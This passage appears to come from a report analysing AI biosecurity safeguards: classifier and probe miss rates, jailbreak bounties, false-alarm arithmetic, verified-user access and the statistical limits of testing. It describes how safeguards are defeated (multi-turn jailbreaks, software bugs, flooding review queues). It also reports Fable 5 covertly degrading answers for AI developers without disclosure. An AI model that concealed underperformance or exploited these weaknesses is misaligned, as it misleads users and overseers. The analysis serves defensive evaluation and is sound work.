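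Training the probe is difficult because each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer before the model has finished it, and a harmful exchange may start harmlessly. Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger it. The training also gives the most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores are highest, so the probe isn't penalized for treating the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

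Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose work it had not used in training. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost as few as a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The two combined worked substantially better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so the probe may provide some of the independence that layered safeguards often lack.

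The 1.4% is probably too favourable an estimate for real attacks. Anthropic ran the probe on recordings, so the testers could not adapt to it. An attack also counted as blocked whenever the classifier intervened, even if the model had already given part of the answer. The researchers acknowledge that this may understate the success rate, and for a few-shot threat the part already given could be the part that matters.

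In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. As with OpenAI's two-tier check, the second stage can't catch anything the first doesn't pass on.

### What 1,700 hours of testing found

The table compares the four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Computing cost is relative to the 2025 design.

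| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

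The clearest result is lower cost. According to Anthropic, the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so computing cost is no longer much of a reason to leave classifiers out.

The improvement in security is less certain, because the last row rests on a single jailbreak. If the final system had been no better than the 2025 design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time, assuming each discovery is independent. Anthropic also changed the tests by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000, and using the classifiers to guard different models.

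Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one who found the high-risk jailbreak needed 30 hours. As an illustration, if testers find one such jailbreak per 1,736 hours on average and every hour is equally likely to produce one, ten people who spend 100 hours each have a 44% chance of finding one between them.

That figure counts only jailbreaks that answer at least six of the eight questions. One that reliably answered five would not count as high-risk, and the illustrative jailbreak with a 30% chance on each question would answer six or more only about 1% of the time. Testers may therefore have obtained single dangerous answers many times, even though Anthropic found that no attack answered all eight questions.

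A bounty can also miss a universal jailbreak that exists. Bounty participants found none for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries, but experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic also discovered during development that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. Even a very accurate classifier cannot block text that a bug keeps from reaching it.

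In December 2025 Anthropic ran a trial of the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Anthropic's own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and compared with that figure the drop is about a third. The 0.05% also includes any dangerous requests that the system correctly flagged, and it doesn't show how many the system missed.

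These results describe the system as it stood at the start of 2026. Anthropic has since retrained its biology classifier, so the current miss rate could be higher or lower.

### OpenAI's monitors

The 96% recall of the fast classifier on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Anthropic's 95% blocking rate measure performance on different tasks. OpenAI's classifier had to detect text about biology, while Anthropic's had to detect attempts to get dangerous help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* draws the same distinction between the two companies' first stages. Detecting a topic is presumably easier, but it leaves the harder task of identifying dangerous requests to OpenAI's slower reasoning model.

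With refusal training alone, ChatGPT agent responded unsafely to 12.1% of the prompts from biology experts. If the fast classifier independently missed 4% of those, the whole system would respond unsafely to about 1 in 200 of all the experts' prompts, even if the reasoning model made no mistakes. An attacker whose attempts each succeeded independently at that rate would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts. This estimate is rough and only illustrative because the two percentages come from different tests.

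Evidence from real use also suggests that some dangerous answers reached users. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in summer 2025. Biology and terrorism experts who read some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts involved in such exchanges. We can't calculate a miss rate from these reports without knowing how many dangerous requests there were and how many received such answers.

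### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better-protected one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, describes the time needed for a jailbreak rising from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* specifies that this is the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, and adds that every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way.

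Increasing the time needed to find a universal jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours stops people who would have tried for more than ten minutes but less than seven hours. This fortyfold increase doesn't necessarily cut the risk fortyfold, because it makes little difference against someone as skilled as AISI's testers who is willing to work for weeks. If seven hours is the average and success is equally likely in every hour (again illustrative), that person has a 97% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within 24 hours of work. The main protection is then that few people who want to cause a catastrophe have such skill, but AISI's times don't measure how many do.

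Getting a single answer past a classifier may also take less time than finding a universal jailbreak. In Anthropic's challenge, hundreds of people got one answer and only four got all eight, so AISI's figure of seven hours probably overestimates the effort needed for a threat that requires only a few answers.

Protection varies by subject and developer. Davies found that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, presumably because developers concentrate their defences on biology. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's explanation that robustness usually depends on "how much company effort and resource" has gone into the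 defences. A government therefore can't assume that the next model will be safer just because it is more capable.

Automation may also make expert hours a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Using such a tool may take much less expertise than building it.

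### Cisco's tests and reports from biologists

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) gives a success rate of 88% in its headline. That number matches a result from an earlier Cisco study, which did not test questions about biological weapons.

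That study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), tested 15 closed models from five companies. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 466 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against five of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
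| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The 88% figure is for xAI's Grok, which wasn't one of the three chatbots in the July story. Conley and Chang also tested the models themselves, and they state that their results don't describe finished products with content filters. Their single prompts worked best for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A biology classifier wouldn't be designed to block most such requests, so the study can't show how well one works.

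The study shows that single-prompt tests can be a very poor guide to how well a model resists a persistent attacker. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 was nine times higher in longer conversations than with single prompts, although the rate against Amazon's models was lower. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut its rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, so developers also need to test the exact configuration that people will use. These rates are per attack, and each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher.

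Cisco's July result is more relevant to few-shot threats because it concerned biological weapons and chatbots that the public uses. It shows that these chatbots' safeguards can fail within a short conversation. Calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how many conversations the researchers tried and in how many the safeguards failed. According to Digital Trends, Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats and co-wrote the May study, told the *Journal* that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

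Biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies had described similar failures in April. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises *New York Times* reporting, several chatbots on the market gave them detailed information about turning pathogens into weapons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient.

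Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. They are arguing that *h* in the risk formula is low, which does not address how often such answers get through. The experts also accept that an attack would still take significant expertise. But if one of these answers did give someone the information they still needed, Anthropic's count of high-risk jailbreaks would include the method that produced it only if that method also worked on at least six of the eight test questions.

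## False alarms and the capacity to handle them

Lowering a classifier's threshold lets fewer dangerous answers through but causes more false alarms. Dangerous requests are so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct alarms even when the classifier is very accurate, and the developer and its users have to deal with all the false ones.

### Why almost every alarm is false

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and that its classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Each day it would flag about 10 dangerous requests and 50,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 5,000 would be correct.

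Bayes' rule gives the general relation. If a share *r* of requests is dangerous, the classifier catches a share *c* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, then the chance that a flagged request really is dangerous is:

P(dangerous | flagged) = r × c / [r × c + (1 − r) × f]

With *r* at 1 in 10 million, false alarms far outnumber correct ones. Catching all ten dangerous requests instead of 99% of them would hardly change the result, but halving the false positive rate would double it. The table gives results for other false positive rates. Its last column assumes that a person spends five minutes on each flag and works eight hours a day.

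| False positive rate | Flags a day | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 101,000 | 10,400 |
| 0.05% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 520 |
| 0.001% | 1,010 | 1 in 102 | 11 |
| 0.00001% | 20 | 1 in 2 | 1 |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. He concluded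 that the false alarm rate limits what such software can do more than the detection rate does. Intrusion records in his example are 200 times as common as dangerous requests in the illustrative AI service, so the AI developer's problem is much harder.

By the same formula, only about one in a billion unflagged requests is dangerous, which still comes to about 36 missed dangerous requests a year. Axelsson saw no cause for concern in the equivalent figure for his network, but that many misses is a concern with a few-shot threat.

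### Human reviewers

At a false positive rate of 0.05%, more than 99.9% of flags in the illustrative service are false, and a reviewer who checks 96 a day will see a real one about once every 53 working days. Staying alert for that long is difficult. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how people handle false alarms in intrusion detection, but he cited research on operators of power stations, mills and ships suggesting that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

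When the review queue is full, the classifier still blocks dangerous answers automatically. But a full queue hampers everything that needs a person, such as banning accounts, alerting the police or noticing that a new jailbreak is spreading. The developer then loses much of its advantage against attackers who need many answers.

More automation can shrink the queue. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a review of the company's August risk assessment, describes how Anthropic uses a second automated stage to monitor its own internal AI agents. This stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and staff read about 50 cases a week. But in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. If a similar stage reduced 50,000 flags to 270, three reviewers could handle them. If it also discarded half of the correct flags, the reviewers would see only five of the ten dangerous requests the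 classifier had caught. The factor of 185 may not carry over to biology questions, because monitoring AI agents is a different task.

Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before acting. An AI service could do this by combining several flags on one user. Suppose 1 user in a million is an attacker, and a user has sent two requests, both dangerous if the user is an attacker. After one flag, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 1 in 500. After a second flag, it is about 80%, provided the classifier's errors are independent.

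A user with many flags is much more likely to be a virologist than an attacker, because virologists ask about viruses all day. Waiting for more flags before acting also assumes that there will be a second dangerous request. For a few-shot threat, the developer has to block at the first flag, and can wait for more flags only when deciding what to do about the account.

An attacker can also deliberately add to the reviewers' load, much as a missile's decoys use up interceptors. The developer can limit the effect by capping how much of the queue any one account can fill and sending reviewers the most serious flags first. The cap works less well if the attacker has many accounts.

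### Computing and users' patience

Computing power is the easiest of these limits to relax, because a small first check can select which requests go to a larger second one. Suppose the second check uses 100 times as much computing power per request as the first (an illustrative figure) and runs on 5.5% of requests, as in Anthropic's latest design. Together, the two checks would use 6.5% of the computing power needed to run the second on every request. Dangerous requests would still be very rare among those reaching the second check. In the illustrative service, it would receive 5.5 million requests a day, of which about 1 in 550,000 would be dangerous.

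The saving depends on what share of requests the first check sends on for further checking. If a news story about an epidemic doubled that share, the total cost would nearly double. A developer needs to decide beforehand what happens to requests it can't check in time during an overload. Letting them through means missing harmful requests, while blocking them causes false alarms that frustrate users.

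That patience depends on more than how often the system intervenes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". But Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that most of the anger was about a different restriction. Fable 5 gave worse answers to people doing advanced AI development, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. A day after the launch, it apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

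Frustrated users can go to a competitor, whose safeguards may be weaker. The covert platform in the chikungunya case already used another company's model for the requests that Claude would refuse. A developer that blocks too much may therefore reduce its own system's miss rate more than it reduces the overall risk.

### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, it was no longer certain that this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work and it worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, a useful step in designing gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic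 had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later said it had accepted many false alarms because misuse in a field like biology "could potentially be catastrophic". It also wanted to release the stronger model soon, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months, including for people with no interest in biology.

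The broad block worked as a very wide safety margin. A classifier's scores contain errors, so a dangerous request near the boundary sometimes looks harmless. Moving the boundary further into harmless territory leaves room for larger errors. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The classifier will miss a dangerous request three units inside the blocked area about once in 740 times, and one two units inside about once in 44 times. The extra unit of margin cuts misses by a factor of 17, but it also blocks every harmless request that falls within that unit.

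Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing outright lowers that cost. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the illustrative service blocks about 5,050 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If a refusal costs a user $5 in lost time and work, each dangerous request blocked costs users about $25,000. If the weaker model gives a decent answer and the user loses only $0.50, the cost is about $2,500. If a dangerous answer causes $10,000 of harm on average, counting the many that cause none, blocking it is worthwhile with fallback but not with refusal. If the average harm is $1 million, blocking is worthwhile with either. (All the dollar amounts are illustrative.) A flag that is almost always wrong can therefore justify withholding an answer, even though it would be poor grounds for banning anyone.

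Sending flagged requests to a weaker model prevents misuse only if that model can't give the attacker the missing answer or its own classifier blocks the request. By August the fallback was Opus 5, which Anthropic says cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can. But Opus 5 also drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour. The fallback model also tends to become more capable over time, so a developer has to keep checking that it is weak enough.

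The August retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People could then ask Fable 5 about their lab results and symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, says that the new model kept Fable 5's biology safeguards.

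The 85% figure is no evidence about the miss rate, which Anthropic didn't publish with the update. Dangerous requests are too rare to visibly affect the total number of fallbacks. Suppose the old classifier caused a million fallbacks, ten of them on dangerous requests. If the new classifier lets through 850,000 of the harmless requests, fallbacks drop by 85.00%, to two decimal places, whether it blocks all ten dangerous requests or lets them all through.

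Anthropic's diagram of the change shows the boundary moving towards dual-use research, meaning work that could serve either good or harmful ends, so the safety margin has shrunk. In the bell-curve example, a developer that reduced the margin from three units to two would have to cut the classifier's errors by a third to keep the miss rate the same. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and it may well have improved by more than enough to offset the smaller margin. Miss rates for the old and new classifiers on the same dangerous requests would show whether it did.

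### Who pays for the false alarms

False alarms affect some users more than others. Suppose biologists send 100,000 of the 100 million daily requests, and all 50,000 false alarms come from their requests. The overall false positive rate is still 0.05%, but the classifier blocks half of the biologists' requests.

False alarms affect some of the customers the developer most wanted to attract. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* points out that Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery while its safeguards sent biology questions to an older model. Anthropic said its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold using Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes such tasks as representative of early drug development, yet the company's most capable model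 blocked life science research for outside scientists. The tenfold figure is the company's own, but missing out on even a much smaller gain would be a real loss for a laboratory.

Benchmarks can hide this loss. Terminal-Bench-Science tests how well AI agents carry out scientific research. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervene. If the blocked tasks are mostly in one field, researchers in that field may find the model useless even though the overall score drops by only 0.7 points.

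Blocking can also hinder people who protect the public from disease. Digital Trends, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. According to Axios' *Hantavirus response raises readiness concerns* (2026), the outbreak, aboard a cruise ship, was under way by mid-May, almost a month before Fable 5 came out, so the researchers may have been using an earlier Claude model with the narrower classifier. If so, even blocking meant for a small set of weapons-related questions obstructed their work.

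Public health experts linked the government's slow response to layoffs and leadership changes at agencies such as the CDC, among other causes, so the classifier was at most one obstacle of several. Even so, false alarms on public health workers' requests offset some of the safety that the classifier provides, because an outbreak, natural or deliberate, kills fewer people if those workers can respond quickly. The *Journal* also reported that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to let their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers.

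Developers' false-positive figures may leave these users out. Anthropic's August announcement counts harmless requests blocked by the safety margin as false positives. When discussing cyber safeguards in its September system card, the company defines them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which would exclude the margin. A vaccine researcher whose dual-use question is blocked on purpose doesn't count under either definition, although the research is harmless. Anthropic could therefore report a large drop in false positives without the researcher noticing any change.

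### Letting verified users through

A developer can reduce these problems by checking who its users are and giving trusted ones a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does this for biologists. It was invitation-only in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, but researchers can now apply. Accepted researchers can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work.

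Moving these people to a separate service lets the developer block more strictly everywhere else. In the illustrative service, suppose the developer verifies the biologists who send 80,000 of the 100,000 professional requests. It could then block every professional biology request from everyone else and cause only 20,000 false alarms a day, down from 50,000. Most ordinary users would hardly notice, because they don't ask such questions.

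Alarms in the verified service are also more likely to be correct. If one of the ten dangerous requests each day comes from a verified account, 1 in 80,000 requests in that service is dangerous, compared with 1 in 10 million overall. Reviewers know who sent each request and can check whether it fits the research the person described when applying.

But the vetting now has to stop much of the misuse that the classifier used to stop. For illustration, suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting verified, verified users face no effective block, and the general classifier misses only 1 in 10,000 requests. The attacker's overall chance of getting an answer is then about 1 in 900, almost all of it through the verified service. An attacker could also get around the classifier by stealing a verified account or recruiting someone who has one. Verified users are also the people most able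 to act on an answer. By Righetti's estimates, someone with a doctorate in wet-lab biology is about 200 times as likely to be able to make a virus as a member of the general public.

A user's credentials are weak evidence of their intentions. The researchers in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, and an identity check would have confirmed that. To exclude them, Anthropic would have had to judge their institutions and projects as well.

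Anthropic has already had trouble with users exempted from its classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people could use the company's models without the biology classifiers, on platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Anthropic left the vetting to outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the records of what the classifiers would have flagged.

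When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from deliberate safety testing. Excluding these left 62, which staff read along with 30 of the test conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. The result depends on Sonnet 5's miss rate, because staff did not read a sample of the conversations it had not flagged.

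Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their shortness is reassuring about weapons that take weeks of advice, but much less so about few-shot threats. In a separate incident, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned through an outside tip.

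These were contractors rather than verified researchers, but for both groups vetting takes the place of a block. Anthropic could review eleven months of the contractors' conversations because it still had them. By default, it keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse, so if it discovered a similar gap in a programme for researchers, it might be able to examine only the last 30 days.

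## What testing and proof can establish

Suppose a developer believes that its safeguard misses at most 1 dangerous request in 10,000, the limit in the worked example for ten attackers who make 100 attempts each. The developer could test this by sending the safeguard dangerous requests and counting how many get through. The test has to be large, but making it large enough is much easier than choosing requests that resemble what attackers will send next year.

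### How many clean trials a target needs

If a safeguard misses each request independently with probability *m*, it gets through *n* trials without a miss with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. After a clean test, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate that would have made such a result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − m)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible:

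m ≈ 3/n

A single miss during the test raises this to about 4.7/n. The table shows the number of trials that different targets need.

| Miss rate to demonstrate | Trials needed if none is a miss | Trials needed if one is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The safeguard also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 1 request in 10,000 would get through 30,000 trials without a miss only 5% of the time, while one that misses 1 in 100,000 would do so about 74% of the time.

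In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take for aircraft. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

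Fixing each bug and testing again still takes too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers of software for the most critical roles usually do not demonstrate rigorously that their software meets those requirements. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high reliability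 before the software is in use. Waiting for evidence from use is a poor option for a few-shot threat, because the first recorded failure could be the catastrophe. A clean record is also weak evidence if the developer doesn't notice most of the dangerous answers the classifier lets through.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard that doesn't require the measurement.

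Classifiers might seem easier to test than the aircraft system in Butler and Finelli's example, because they are allowed to fail more often. At ten inputs a second, the aircraft system may fail on at most about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵, while the classifier may miss 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli also describe an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing shortens the wait for a first failure from a million years to about 16 days. In the worked example, the ten attackers send 1,000 requests a year in total, so 30,000 automated trials are equivalent to 30 years of attacks.

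Someone still has to judge whether each answer was dangerous, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking a result often takes longer than producing it. Grading errors also weaken the test. If the grader recognises only half of the dangerous answers, the developer needs twice as many clean trials to support the same claim.

A developer can't avoid the large test by testing each layer separately, because the layers may not fail independently. For three layers that each miss 4.6% of requests, 65 clean trials of each would support that figure, and together they would miss about 1 in 10,000 if they failed independently. Confirming the combined rate still takes about 30,000 tests of the whole stack. Butler and Finelli made the same point about redundant versions of a program, and concluded that no practical experiment could establish independence at that level.

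Retraining the classifier also restarts the count of tests passed without a miss. Results from last month's version do not directly measure the miss rate of this month's, and prompts that the developer used for retraining are no longer a fair test. Fast repair is one of the main advantages of classifiers over missile defences, but it makes a low miss rate harder to demonstrate.

### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

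The 3/n rule holds only if the test requests are a random sample of the requests the safeguard will face. No one can take such a sample of future attacks, because attackers will look for methods that the tests left out. If 1% of next year's attacks use methods unlike anything in the test, even a billion trials without a miss can't rule out a miss rate of 1 in 100.

Large automated tests can also contain far fewer independent trials than they appear to. Suppose a developer combines 1,000 known jailbreak techniques with 3,000 dangerous questions and gets three million clean results. If a technique tends to work on every question or on none, the developer has run only about 1,000 independent trials, one for each technique. Under the 3/n rule, the chance that the next technique works could still be as high as 0.3%. An attacker who tries 100 new techniques could then have up to a 26% chance of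 finding one that works, and even this assumes that the new techniques are no better than the old ones.

Human testers invent new methods, so the hours they spend may be a better measure of testing than the number of prompts they send. If every hour is equally likely to produce a bypass, a team that finds none in *n* hours can be 95% confident that finding one takes at least *n*/3 hours on average. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, so the minimum for that average is only about 1,000 hours. This bound applies only to people with similar skills and motivation.

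Shah and colleagues note that a real attacker might put in much more effort than the developer's red team. To compensate, they suggest giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a looser threshold that makes the system easier to attack. They also suggest keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so they are less likely to share blind spots. These measures make the test more demanding, but no one knows how many hours an outsider would need to match an hour of red-teaming with inside knowledge.

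### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test that produces no dangerous answers doesn't show that some requests came much closer to getting one than others. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request might get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures too rare to show up in a test. They point out that a typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

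For each query in a small test, the researchers measure the elicitation probability *p*, which is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the highest score among *n* queries should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of *n*. The researchers therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

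Suppose the worst query in 100 gets a dangerous answer once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst in 1,000 gets one once in 10⁴ tries. Making the test ten times larger cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase cuts the exponent by a third again, so the worst query in 10,000 should get a dangerous answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could therefore forecast a serious weakness before seeing any dangerous answers.

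Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 AI-written queries for each. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Some were much further off, and the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method.

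The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled many complete answers to each query and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts can go beyond the 3/n rule. After 900 clean trials, the rule cannot show that the miss rate is below 1 in 300, or predict whether the worst of 90,000 requests will succeed. But the forecasts depend on future queries coming from the same source as the test queries. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's responses, and the largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, but checking that would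 have been too expensive.

The method is most useful for the scattered errors that ordinary requests and known attacks produce. These errors matter for a few-shot threat. Jones and colleagues found that many queries, each with a tiny probability of producing a harmful answer, can add up to a high chance of at least one. The method may miss a universal jailbreak invented after the test, because the ten highest scores may not reflect it.

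### An example safety case

A low miss rate is only one part of an argument that a model is safe to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could connect tests of its safeguards to an estimate of harm. In the example, a hypothetical developer aims to show that the expected harm from its AI assistant stays below a chosen threshold. Researchers at Redwood Research and AISI were among the paper's contributors.

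The attacker in the example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Threat experts first write requests that represent the help such a person would need. A red team then tries to get the guarded assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unguarded model's answer, and records how many requests each tester has gotten fulfilled after a given time.

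Bans would interrupt the testers' work, so the developer measures their effect separately. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer lets them continue but adds to their recorded time the time needed to get a new account. Another team estimates how long that takes by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the testers' results into E(r), an estimate of the time an attacker must spend evading the safeguards to get *r* answers.

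The next step converts this delay into risk. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model makes *Q* useful requests a day, so *r* requests take r/Q days, and let p₀(t) be the chance of success after *t* days of work. With safeguards, reaching the same chance of success takes E(r) longer:

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

Here p₁ is the chance of success with the guarded model. For each length of time an attacker might work, the developer multiplies p₁ by the share of attackers willing to work that long. The developer then adds up the results and multiplies the total by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the harm that the release adds.

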